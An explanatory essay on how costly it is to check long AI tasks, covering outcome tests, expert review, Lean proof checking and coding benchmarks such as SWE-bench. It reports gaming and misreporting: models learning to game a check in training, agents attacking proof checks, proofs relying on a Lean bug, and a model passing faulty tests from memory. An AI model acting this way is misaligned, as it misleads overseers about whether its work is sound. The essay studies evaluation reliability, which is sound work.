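# Which long AI tasks can be checked cheaply by their outcome, and which must be read

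## What it costs to check a long task

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, running programs, looking things up and correcting its own mistakes. Agents now take on work that would occupy a skilled person for days. Somebody then has to check whether the work is good, and the effort this takes can differ greatly between two tasks of the same length.

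Suppose a company gives an agent two jobs, each of which would take a skilled person about a week. The first is to write a program that merges customer records from two databases. This job comes with 200 tests, each pairing a sample input with the output the program should produce. The second is to write a report on whether the company should start selling in Brazil.

To check the program, the company runs the tests and waits a minute. The tests give it some real information, but less than they seem to. Tom Cunningham's *LLM verification* (2025) puts "code passes a specific test" among the things that take little work to check, and "code fulfills a specification" (the written statement of what the work must do) among those that take a lot. The report has no tests to run, so someone who knows the Brazilian market has to read it, follow the argument, look up the sources and decide whether the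 advice is wise. The best evidence will be how the venture goes, which won't be known for a few years.

The tests are an outcome check, a procedure that accepts or scores finished work without anyone reading it. Proof checkers and profit figures are also outcome checks. So is a second AI model that grades the work, since no person reads it, although the model's verdict is much less definitive than a test result. The report needs expert reading, in which a qualified person examines the work itself to judge its quality. Either method can produce a false pass, which accepts bad work, or a false rejection, which refuses good work. The feedback delay is the time between finishing the work and learning whether it was good. Much of the writing on AI calls both methods "verification". Engineers use "verification" only for checking whether work meets its specification, and "validation" for checking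 whether it serves its purpose.

Task length is usually measured by how long a skilled human would need, and an AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection, fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that duration, and finds where the curve crosses 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The tasks are mostly software tasks, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, includes that restriction in the definition. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) stresses that a time horizon of eight hours means the AI can replace eight hours of human labour half the time, usually working much faster, and not that it can work alone for eight hours. The method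 also requires every attempt to be marked as a success or failure, so it can't include tasks that nobody can mark.

### The price of one attempt

The cost of checking one attempt at a task is

F/N + m + rR

The building cost, F, is the cost of creating the check once, for example by writing tests or preparing an answer key. N is the number of attempts that will share the check. The running cost, m, is the cost of applying it to one attempt. A person still reads a fraction r of the results afterwards, and each reading costs R. A company that builds no check and reads everything spends R on each attempt.

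Suppose a check takes 30 hours to build, and an expert can read the results of each attempt at the task in 4 hours. Assume for now that the check takes no time to run and that nobody reads anything afterwards. The check isn't worth building for a single attempt, but from the eighth attempt on it takes less time than reading. For 1,000 attempts, the check still takes 30 hours in total, or just under two minutes per attempt, while reading all the results would take 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work. The same check would therefore save time for an AI company that trains a model on thousands of attempts, but not for a customer who wants the job done once.

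The picture changes when some of the results still need a reader:

| Attempts sharing the check | No results read | 10% read | 49% read | Reading everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 hours | 30.4 hours | 31.96 hours | 4 hours |
| 10 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 4.96 hours | 4 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.03 hours | 0.43 hours | 1.99 hours | 4 hours |

Repetition wears down the building cost but leaves rR alone. In the bottom row, nearly everything that remains of the price is human reading.

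The 49% comes from *The Checking Problem* by the independent researcher Prerit Ahuja (2026), who ran six kinds of document work from financial services through four families of AI models. When a tool gave bare answers, a reviewer had no basis for skipping any of them, so r was 100%. When the tool also had to cite a source passage and state its confidence in each answer, the reviewer could start with the least confident answers and stop after 49% of them. The remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the tool re-read its own work reduced the share to 44%, but the job took 2.3 times as long as with the bare tool, and the errors stayed within tolerance slightly less often. These were short jobs, many with exact right answers, on documents tidier than real ones, so r could easily be higher for a week of open-ended work.

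The cost of running an AI checker varies widely. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model checks several attempts at a long task and picks one, at $1.44 per task with one model and $3.92 with a more expensive one. Both are far less than the cost of four hours of an expert's time. But *Sherlock* (2025) reports that AI checkers can multiply the cost of a piece of work by up to 53, because they call the model repeatedly. A check can therefore cost much less than a human reader but much more than the attempt it checks. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a cost model for estimating how often a model is right. In that model, an AI judge saves money only when human labels cost more than a break-even price, and a sufficiently poor judge doesn't save money at any label price.

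*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (R. Jiaqi Ma, 2026) lists what a reader of a scientific paper has to do: identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover assumptions the author never wrote down, test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge the methods, and keep track of the caveats. Every new reader has to repeat this work. Ma proposes that authors record the structure of the argument once, as a graph of claims and evidence, so that readers can inspect it piece by piece. In the formula, this trades more work up front for a lower R.

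If R stays high while AI reduces the effort needed to do the work, reading becomes the bottleneck. Suppose an organisation has 400 hours, and each attempt takes the equivalent of one hour to produce and four hours to read. It can produce and read 80 attempts. Halving the production time raises that to 88, while halving the reading time raises it to 133. *NOVA* (2026) derives a general form of this result: when checking takes far more resources than producing, the capacity to check limits the rate of discovery. Its model also allows the resources needed for checking to grow faster than the length of the work being checked, which would make long tasks disproportionately hard to check.

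### What gets through

The formula doesn't account for how accurate a check is. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a hard task and 20 of them are good. If the check accepts all 20 good attempts and 10% of the 80 bad ones, then 28 attempts pass, and 8 of those, or about 29%, are bad.

The share of accepted results that are bad depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. If only 5 attempts in 100 are good, the same check accepts 5 good results and, on average, 9.5 bad ones, so about two thirds of what it accepts is bad. A check that works well on tasks within an agent's reach can therefore be close to useless on tasks at the edge of its ability.

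Better agents may not solve the problem, even though more of their attempts are good, because their mistakes may be harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers without seeing the right ones. The judges caught the mistakes of weak models much more often than those of strong models. Suppose an agent improves until half its attempts are good, but its failures become so plausible that 40% of them pass the check. Out of 100 attempts, 50 good ones and 20 bad ones pass, so the bad share of those that pass is again 29%. These figures are invented, and the models in the experiment were small by current standards, but the example shows that a less effective check can cancel out the gains from a better agent.

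A good check can make up for a lot of missing capability. Without one, the agent itself has to be very reliable. METR remarks that some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is poor are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. With a check that accepts all good work and a tenth of the bad, an agent that succeeds 83% of the time would deliver the same quality, because only about 2% of the accepted work would be bad.

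False passes also do damage in training, which rewards a model for whatever the check accepts. The 8 bad attempts earn the same reward as the 20 good ones, so the model may learn to produce more bad attempts. This is one way a model can learn to game a check, which means raising the measured result without doing the work the check was meant to measure.

False rejections can be just as hard to notice. In Ahuja's study, one answer key wrongly classed a client as meeting certain legal size thresholds when the client's figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic safeguard in the study missed the error, which was found only because somebody investigated a result that looked implausible.

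### Wei's law

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned the ease of checking into a prediction about which tasks AI will master. Wei, an AI researcher, lists five properties that make a task easy to check for the purposes of training:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
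4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

Wei's "verifier's law" says that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. Wei adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, gets a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The model learns more when it makes more attempts and the scores are more informative. Andrej Karpathy makes a similar claim in *Verifiability*, that the model must be able to start afresh, make a great many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. Starting afresh isn't on Wei's list, but it matters for long tasks because some of them, such as a company's first entry into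 Brazil, can't be repeated the way a program's tests can.

The merging program does well on Wei's criteria. The tests are quick, they run in parallel, and the share of tests passed gives a rough ranking. Their noise depends on how well they cover what the program has to do. The strategy report fails on speed and scale, and probably on noise.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and enough test cases make a coding problem quick to mark. This advance work is F in the formula. Training spreads F over so many attempts that the share per attempt is close to zero, so a task can count as easy to check in Wei's sense while a customer with a single job is still better off checking it by reading.

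Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. But he also notes that hard-to-check benchmarks struggle to become popular, so there are few failures on them to compare with these successes. More recent results fit his claim. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, while models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that tasks with harder-to-check answers may not have seen the same acceleration. This evidence supports the view that AI tends to do better on tasks that are easier to check, but nobody has measured checkability well enough to show that the relationship is proportional.

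### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of this rests on the belief that checking work is generally easier than doing it. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Computer scientists have formalized a related idea. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve.

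*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a biased sample of problems, chosen because their solutions are easy to check. The essay's counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, since it can print one word and end. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops, as Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* recounts. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

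The reply in the discussion gives everyday examples of checking being easier than doing: reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. As for the halting problem, a customer who wants a program that halts doesn't have to accept every program that does. If the customer can't tell whether a program halts, they can send it back and ask for one that obviously does.

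The objector answers that the everyday cases look easy because nobody expects the checker to catch everything, and reviewers often miss errors. Sending back doubtful cases also works badly against an adversary, a person or AI looking for work that will fool the checker. The checker has to cover every place a flaw could be hidden, because the adversary needs only one that gets missed. For the same reason, proving that software is secure is harder than writing secure software.

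The other side replies that a hidden flaw may be very hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, and that other AI systems can do the pointing. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, makes the same argument about bugs in a large body of code in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) provides some experimental support. It compared asking a model many times for its verdict on a solution with having the model propose specific errors and then test whether each is real. The second method caught at least as many wrong solutions at every amount of computation shown, and usually more. Neither method can assure us that no flaw remains. As one participant in the original argument noticed, repeatedly finding and fixing bugs never establishes that the work is fine.

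*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces much of a wider disagreement about AI to how easy it is to check work. In the essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, represents the view that checking is easy enough for people to delegate most work, including research on making AI safe. The essay takes the opposite view, arguing that almost any household object, if researched in depth, will usually turn out to be worse than it should be in ways the buyer never noticed. It offers no survey of household goods to support this, and concedes that a proper test would be costly.

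Part of the disagreement is over two different claims, that checking is easier than producing and that checking is easy. Only the first is true of a week-long job that takes three days to check. The objection is right about problems in general, but the reply holds for much ordinary delegation, where the customer can insist on work in a form that is easy to check and can tolerate some misses. The reply works less well for the strategy report. A customer who keeps sending reports back until one looks obviously right is selecting for that appearance, which an agent may find easier to produce than good advice.

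### Hard to check, for different reasons

Tasks can be hard to check for different reasons. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, and separates two causes. Either the goal is unclear, or the goal is clear but success is hard to confirm. It helps to divide hard-to-check tasks further, because the remedies differ.

Some checks are possible but laborious. Mochen Yang's *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of pulling one number out of a particular table in each of a million PDFs. Every answer is plainly right or wrong, but checking it means opening the file and finding the table, which repeats the whole job. Yang doubts that a second model would help much, since it would face the same difficulty as the first. Spending more money on checking does help, and so does spot-checking a sample if the customer wants the error rate and doesn't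 need every number to be right. Cunningham suggests breaking the check into parts, such as whether a legal memo cites its cases accurately or whether a tax return satisfies each rule.

Other checks are slow. Wei's example is a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. The formula has no term for this delay, which extra money often can't shorten. Waiting doesn't always produce an answer. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes a hypothetical product built by 100 workers, each responsible for one part, that fails if any part is bad. When the product fails, a worker who made one connector still doesn't know whether the connector was good, and finding out would be a large project in itself.

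In disputed cases, experts broadly agree on what good work would look like but reach different verdicts on the same piece. One reading costs R and gives one noisy opinion. More readers, at R each, can average out some of the noise but can't remove a mistake they all share.

Finally, there may be no agreed standard to apply, in practical work as well as in judging whether a poem is beautiful. Ma notes that the significance of a scientific result depends partly on what the field cares about, so two careful reviewers who care about different things can disagree without either having made an error. More reading won't settle their disagreement unless people first agree on what they want.

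A task can be hard to check in several of these ways at once. The Brazil report takes a long time to read properly, and its results won't be known for years. Two experts might well disagree about its sales forecast. And if the directors have never decided whether they want growth or safety, there is no fact yet about which recommendation is right.

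## Mathematical proofs checked by a computer

A computer can check a finished proof without repeating the search for it, even if that search took decades. The proof must be written in a language precise enough for a machine to test every step. People or AI agents write definitions, theorems and proofs in such a language using a program called a proof assistant. Much of the recent AI work on formal proofs uses Lean, a proof assistant whose users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics.

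### How Lean checks a proof

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean it looks roughly like this:

```
def IsEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines n as even if n = 2k for some natural number k. The next two lines formally state that if m and n are even, so is m + n. The last three lines prove it. Since m and n are even, there are numbers a and b with m = 2a and n = 2b. The proof uses a + b as the k for m + n, which leaves the equation m + n = 2(a + b). The built-in arithmetic routine `omega` proves this equation.

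Routines like `omega` are tactics, programs that construct pieces of a proof. A tactic has to write out whatever it finds in full in Lean's core language, where a statement is a type (in the programmer's sense) and a proof is an expression of that type. A small program, the kernel, then checks that each step of the proof supplies what the rule of inference requires and yields the conclusion claimed for it. According to Lean's manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic doesn't threaten the soundness of the system. This matters for AI because, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, a program of any complexity can produce a proof without adding to what the user has to trust.

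The kernel checks only the finished proof, so its running time doesn't depend on the effort of producing the proof, including any failed attempts. It depends on the length of the written-out proof and on any calculations the proof requires, which can be long even when the proof is short. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, has details of two AI-written formalisations from 2026. One has 10,445 lines and took ten days and about $6,300 in model fees. The other is about half as long but took 35 days and about $15,000.

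Most of the effort goes into getting a proof into this form. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, estimate that a person might need ten times as long to write a formal proof as an ordinary one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* gives two reasons: Lean requires even the trivial steps, and a formalisation can draw on only the small fraction of mathematics that people have already formalised. Anthropic's model Claude formalised the proof in 11 days, although people had expected it to take years. The result has about 100,000 lines of Lean for each page of the original, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. That is too much for anyone to read, but Lean can check the proof without anyone reading it all.

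An agent can also attack the check itself. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones, and recommends checking these with a tool named comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the agent's proof in a sandbox, checks the exported proof with the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the file. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a tactic report success for a theorem that had never passed the ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

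### What someone still has to read

Even with a perfect kernel and a secure sandbox, the trusted file may contain the wrong theorem. Suppose a mathematician is interested in polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 1, and writes this definition: "f has odd coefficients if, for every natural number i, the coefficient of xⁱ in f is odd." An agent then proves that every polynomial with odd coefficients has degree at least 100. The polynomial x² + 3x + 1 has degree 2, so something has gone wrong, but every step of the proof is valid:

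1. Let f be a polynomial with odd coefficients, and let d be its degree.
2. By the definition, the coefficient of xᵈ⁺¹ in f is odd.
3. But f has no xᵈ⁺¹ term, so that coefficient is 0, which is even.
4. This is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that f has degree at least 100.

No polynomial satisfies the definition, so the theorem is vacuously true. Requiring odd coefficients only for i up to the degree fixes the definition. The theorem about degree is invented, but the faulty definition comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems in Lean led by Google DeepMind. Its contributors have since corrected the definition. Lean's arithmetic can cause similar mistakes. Natural-number subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero.

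Somebody therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. The proof may use thousands of other results, but they can't change what the statement means. Yanahama and Sannai (2026) built a tool that picks out the material that can affect the statement's meaning. In three projects consisting mostly of proofs, this left out 94–99% of the material on average. In the cost formula, R (the cost of one expert reading) now covers the statement and its definitions, however long the agent worked on the proof.

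### How often the statement is wrong

Ospanov and colleagues examined miniF2F, a standard set of 488 competition problems, each written in both English and Lean. The two versions disagreed for more than half of the problems, and the Lean version was often easier. They also tested AI systems that translate English problems into Lean. An automatic judge rated 97% of one translator's output correct, but human reviewers accepted only 66% of it. For another translator, the figures were about 98% and 89%. When they combined translation with proving and gave credit only for proofs of the original problem, the best accuracy was about 36%, although earlier work had reported 97% for translation and 69% for proving.

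These errors can produce a false pass when a statement is too weak, but they can also make a capable prover look incapable when a statement is impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five problem collections and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the computer could prove that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The versions overlap, so there are fewer than 398 distinct faults. The researchers then repaired 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two AI provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the repaired ones.

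An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found that at least 14 didn't match their sources. Four were unprovable, seven had shifted in meaning without becoming easier, and only three were weaker than intended. Faulty statements are therefore fairly common, but few of them make an agent's task easier. The contributors also have AI provers try to prove and disprove statements in the collection, and when they inspect the results, they mostly find faulty statements. Lean may be more useful here for finding what a problem's author forgot to write down than for judging the answer.

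Careful experts make these mistakes too. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from a top mathematics journal. They wrote the statements by hand, and reviewers with experience in both Lean and the relevant fields checked each one in depth. AI models then audited the results and found mistakes in the team's statements for 11 of the 50 papers. The reviewers had missed these mistakes even though each statement was short compared with its proof. For seven more papers, the audit showed that the published theorem was false as written, usually because the paper had left out a trivial assumption.

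Computers can't yet check some theorems. Mathlib still lacks basic definitions in areas such as symplectic geometry, and its users will need a long time to add them. Browning and colleagues chose their 50 mostly from those of 207 papers whose results were easiest to state.

### The results of late 2026

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the trivial cases of the zero point and the whole space. A bounded linear operator is a well-behaved rule for moving the points of a space, a Hilbert space is one where points have distances and angles, and a closed subspace is one that contains all its limit points. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. The paper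 is only five pages long (Antipov, 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*).

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the 3,753 lines of Lean from their source, and three separate checkers accepted the proof. The auditors also examined each part of the formal statement. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed counterexamples on Banach spaces, which have distances but not necessarily angles. If the formal statement had allowed any Banach space, the kernel could have accepted a valid proof of a decades-old result. When the auditors deleted the word "closed" from the statement, the proof failed, as it should have, and they proved that the altered statement was false.

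Two preprints from 2023 had claimed the opposite answer. Ordinarily, a mathematician would have to look for the mistake in each. *Go Check Yourself* concludes that both are wrong unless there is a fault in Lean's logic, its checkers or Mathlib's definitions, and nobody had to find either mistake to conclude this.

A week earlier, the AI company OpenAI had released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Kalai (2026) discusses it among other AI results in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polyhedron's diameter is the smallest number of edges that is always enough to get from one corner to another. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, recounts that Warren Hirsch asked whether a polyhedron with n facets in d dimensions always has a diameter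 of at most n − d. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a counterexample with a diameter of 1.05(n − d). That left open the weaker conjecture that some polynomial in n and d bounds the diameter of every polyhedron.

OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the preprint comes with Lean-checked proofs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing time the result took or how much people steered the model, but checking the proof doesn't require knowing either. A reader still has to check that the formal statement asks for one polynomial that works for all polyhedra. If each polyhedron could have its own polynomial, the conjecture would be trivially true, since a large enough constant would do.

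People checking Anthropic's lattice papers had to read well beyond the formal statements. Lattices are regular grids of points, and new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers rely on the difficulty of certain lattice problems. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with proofs formalised in Lean. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that attacks module lattices, the structured lattices used in the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) cautions that a formally correct theorem is not necessarily equivalent to every published claim about it, and points to news coverage that described the work as cracking advanced encryption.

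Whether the attack threatens the standards depends on numbers that its headline bound doesn't specify. A module lattice consists of k components, each of size n. For a fixed k, the attack takes about n^(c·log₂ n) steps, where c is some constant. A proof of this bound can show that c exists without giving its value. At n = 256, the size in both standards, the attack takes 2^(64c) steps. That would be 2⁶⁴ steps if c were 1, which should worry anyone using the standards, but 2¹⁰²⁴ if c were 16, which is too many to carry out.

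CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) assessed whether the attack threatens the new standards. CIRG, a panel of cryptographers, had two weeks with the results before publication. It used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need, and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. It also noted that the attack's advantage appears as n grows, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and increase k for more security. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards, but expected somebody to improve the attack soon. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also advised users to change nothing for now, and thought that working out the consequences would take weeks or months.

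### Proved software

A proof assistant can also check proofs about programs. Engineers use its language to write a specification and a precise description of what the program's code does, then prove that the program meets the specification for every possible input. Chip designers use related tools on circuits.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved about 8,700 lines of its C code correct, using about 200,000 lines of proof in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 23 for each line of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the code took just over two person-years.

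In their proof, Klein's team assumed that the C compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. The team also had to get the formal specification right, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that it took extensive revision to make it match the behaviour the developers intended. Even a specification that matches those intentions can be wrong for the system's purpose.

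AI has probably made such proofs much cheaper, although the most concrete prices come from mathematics. If a person-year costs $150,000, the seL4 proof cost about $3 million, or $15 a line. The two formalisations on Reservoir cost about $0.60 and $3 a line in model fees. Those fees leave out the time of the people who ran the agents, and a line of Lean about pure mathematics doesn't take the same amount of work as a line of Isabelle about C code. We therefore can't use these figures to estimate how much cheaper another seL4 proof would be.

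The effort of reading may not fall as far. One project that Yanahama and Sannai tested, a formalisation of the digital signature scheme XMSS, consists largely of definitions. Their tool could rule out only 27% of it, so a person checking what the theorems meant would still have had to consider the other 73%.

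## Code changes checked by tests

A proof like the one for seL4 covers every input a program could receive. Developers rarely write such proofs and usually just test a program on some chosen inputs. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, includes a typical small example, a function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting visible characters. A family emoji has to count as one character, though a computer stores it as several joined symbols. The function's developer wrote 26 tests. One runs the function on "hello" with the positions 0 and 3, and passes if the result is "hel".

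Many benchmarks for coding agents use tests like these. Researchers take a problem already fixed in an open-source project, restore the code to just before the fix, and give the agent a description of the problem. The agent changes the code without seeing the tests. A script then runs the tests that came with the human fix. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already passed and should still pass if the change hasn't broken anything they cover. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this procedure for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 Python projects that AI companies have widely used to measure coding ability since 2024.

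This check takes almost no setup because the tests already exist, and running them takes very little computing time. But the tests only cover what the program does on the inputs somebody thought to try. They can't show whether the new code is readable, follows the project's conventions, or duplicates an existing function. They also can't show whether the documentation is right or whether the agent wrote useful tests of its own. These things matter to a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge (accept into the project), because somebody will have to work on the code later.

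### What readers find in code that passes

METR's August 2025 study measured how much passing tests leaves unchecked. It used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human developers 20 minutes to four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, passed all the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's changes, each for a different task, and judged that none could be merged as they stood.

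Four of the 15 had passed the tests. The table gives the share of changes with each kind of fault:

| Fault | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

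The tests checked the main function fairly well, since it worked in three of the four changes that passed. In the other rows, the changes that passed look much like those that failed, but four passing changes are far too few to measure the difference.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four changes that passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. The average for all 15 changes was 42 minutes. METR calls these figures very rough, and its researchers read the changes rather than the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have strict standards that a small company's internal tool might not need. Still, a customer who saw only the test results would have expected the four changes to need no repair.

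In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models, covering 95 problems. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers weren't told who had written each change. They either accepted each one or requested revisions and gave a reason.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which had already been merged into the real projects. Expert reading is therefore noisy too, though some of the disagreement was over finishing touches. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

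METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 58 problems out of 100 and the maintainers accept its changes for 23, which is close to what the study's averages imply. The raw gap is 35 points. Dividing 23 by 0.68 gives about 34, so the adjusted gap is 24 points, the study's main result. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for their own inconsistency.

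Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some didn't solve the problem, even though they passed every test. The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also judged more of its test-passing changes functionally wrong. Most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

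METR cautions that the study doesn't show that the agents couldn't have satisfied the maintainers, because they had only one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. But someone has to read each new attempt. In the example above, the maintainers accept 23 of the 58 changes that pass the tests, or 40%. If every revised version had the same 40% chance, a change would need 2.5 readings on average, compared with about 1.5 for changes written by humans. Good comments should lower both numbers.

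The study has other limits. The changes were short, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated tools. METR also told them to ignore the requirement that a change come with its own tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is now more than a year old, and current models may do better.

It is unclear from the study whether the gap between test scores and the maintainers' acceptance rate is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rate, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend either way. In one of the three projects, the gap narrowed.

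### Good fixes that tests refuse

Borrowed tests also cause false rejections. Their author wrote them to check one particular fix and may have tested details that another good fix would handle differently.

OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that only code written in one specific way could pass. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool show the types of variables. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function from the human fix that the description doesn't mention. A correct solution without a function of that name therefore fails at the import, before its behavior is tested.

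In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests covered behavior that the problem description didn't ask for. For example, a developer on the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three faults in one change, but the benchmark's description mentions only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are flawed, and OpenAI audited only problems that were difficult for o3. METR's maintainers also reviewed some changes that had failed the tests, and found good ones for only one of 27 problems. The two results are compatible because OpenAI picked problems that were likely to have faulty tests, and METR's maintainers could reject a working fix for its style. If that fix had also failed the tests, the failure wouldn't count as a mistake.

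A model that has memorised the answer can still pass a faulty test. The problems come from public projects, and all the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. A capable model that had never seen the project would fail such a problem.

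In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks results on the older benchmark, now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

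Some of these flaws make a task too easy. The engineers thought the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was inadequate tests that let incomplete work pass. The agents put that figure at 4.1%.

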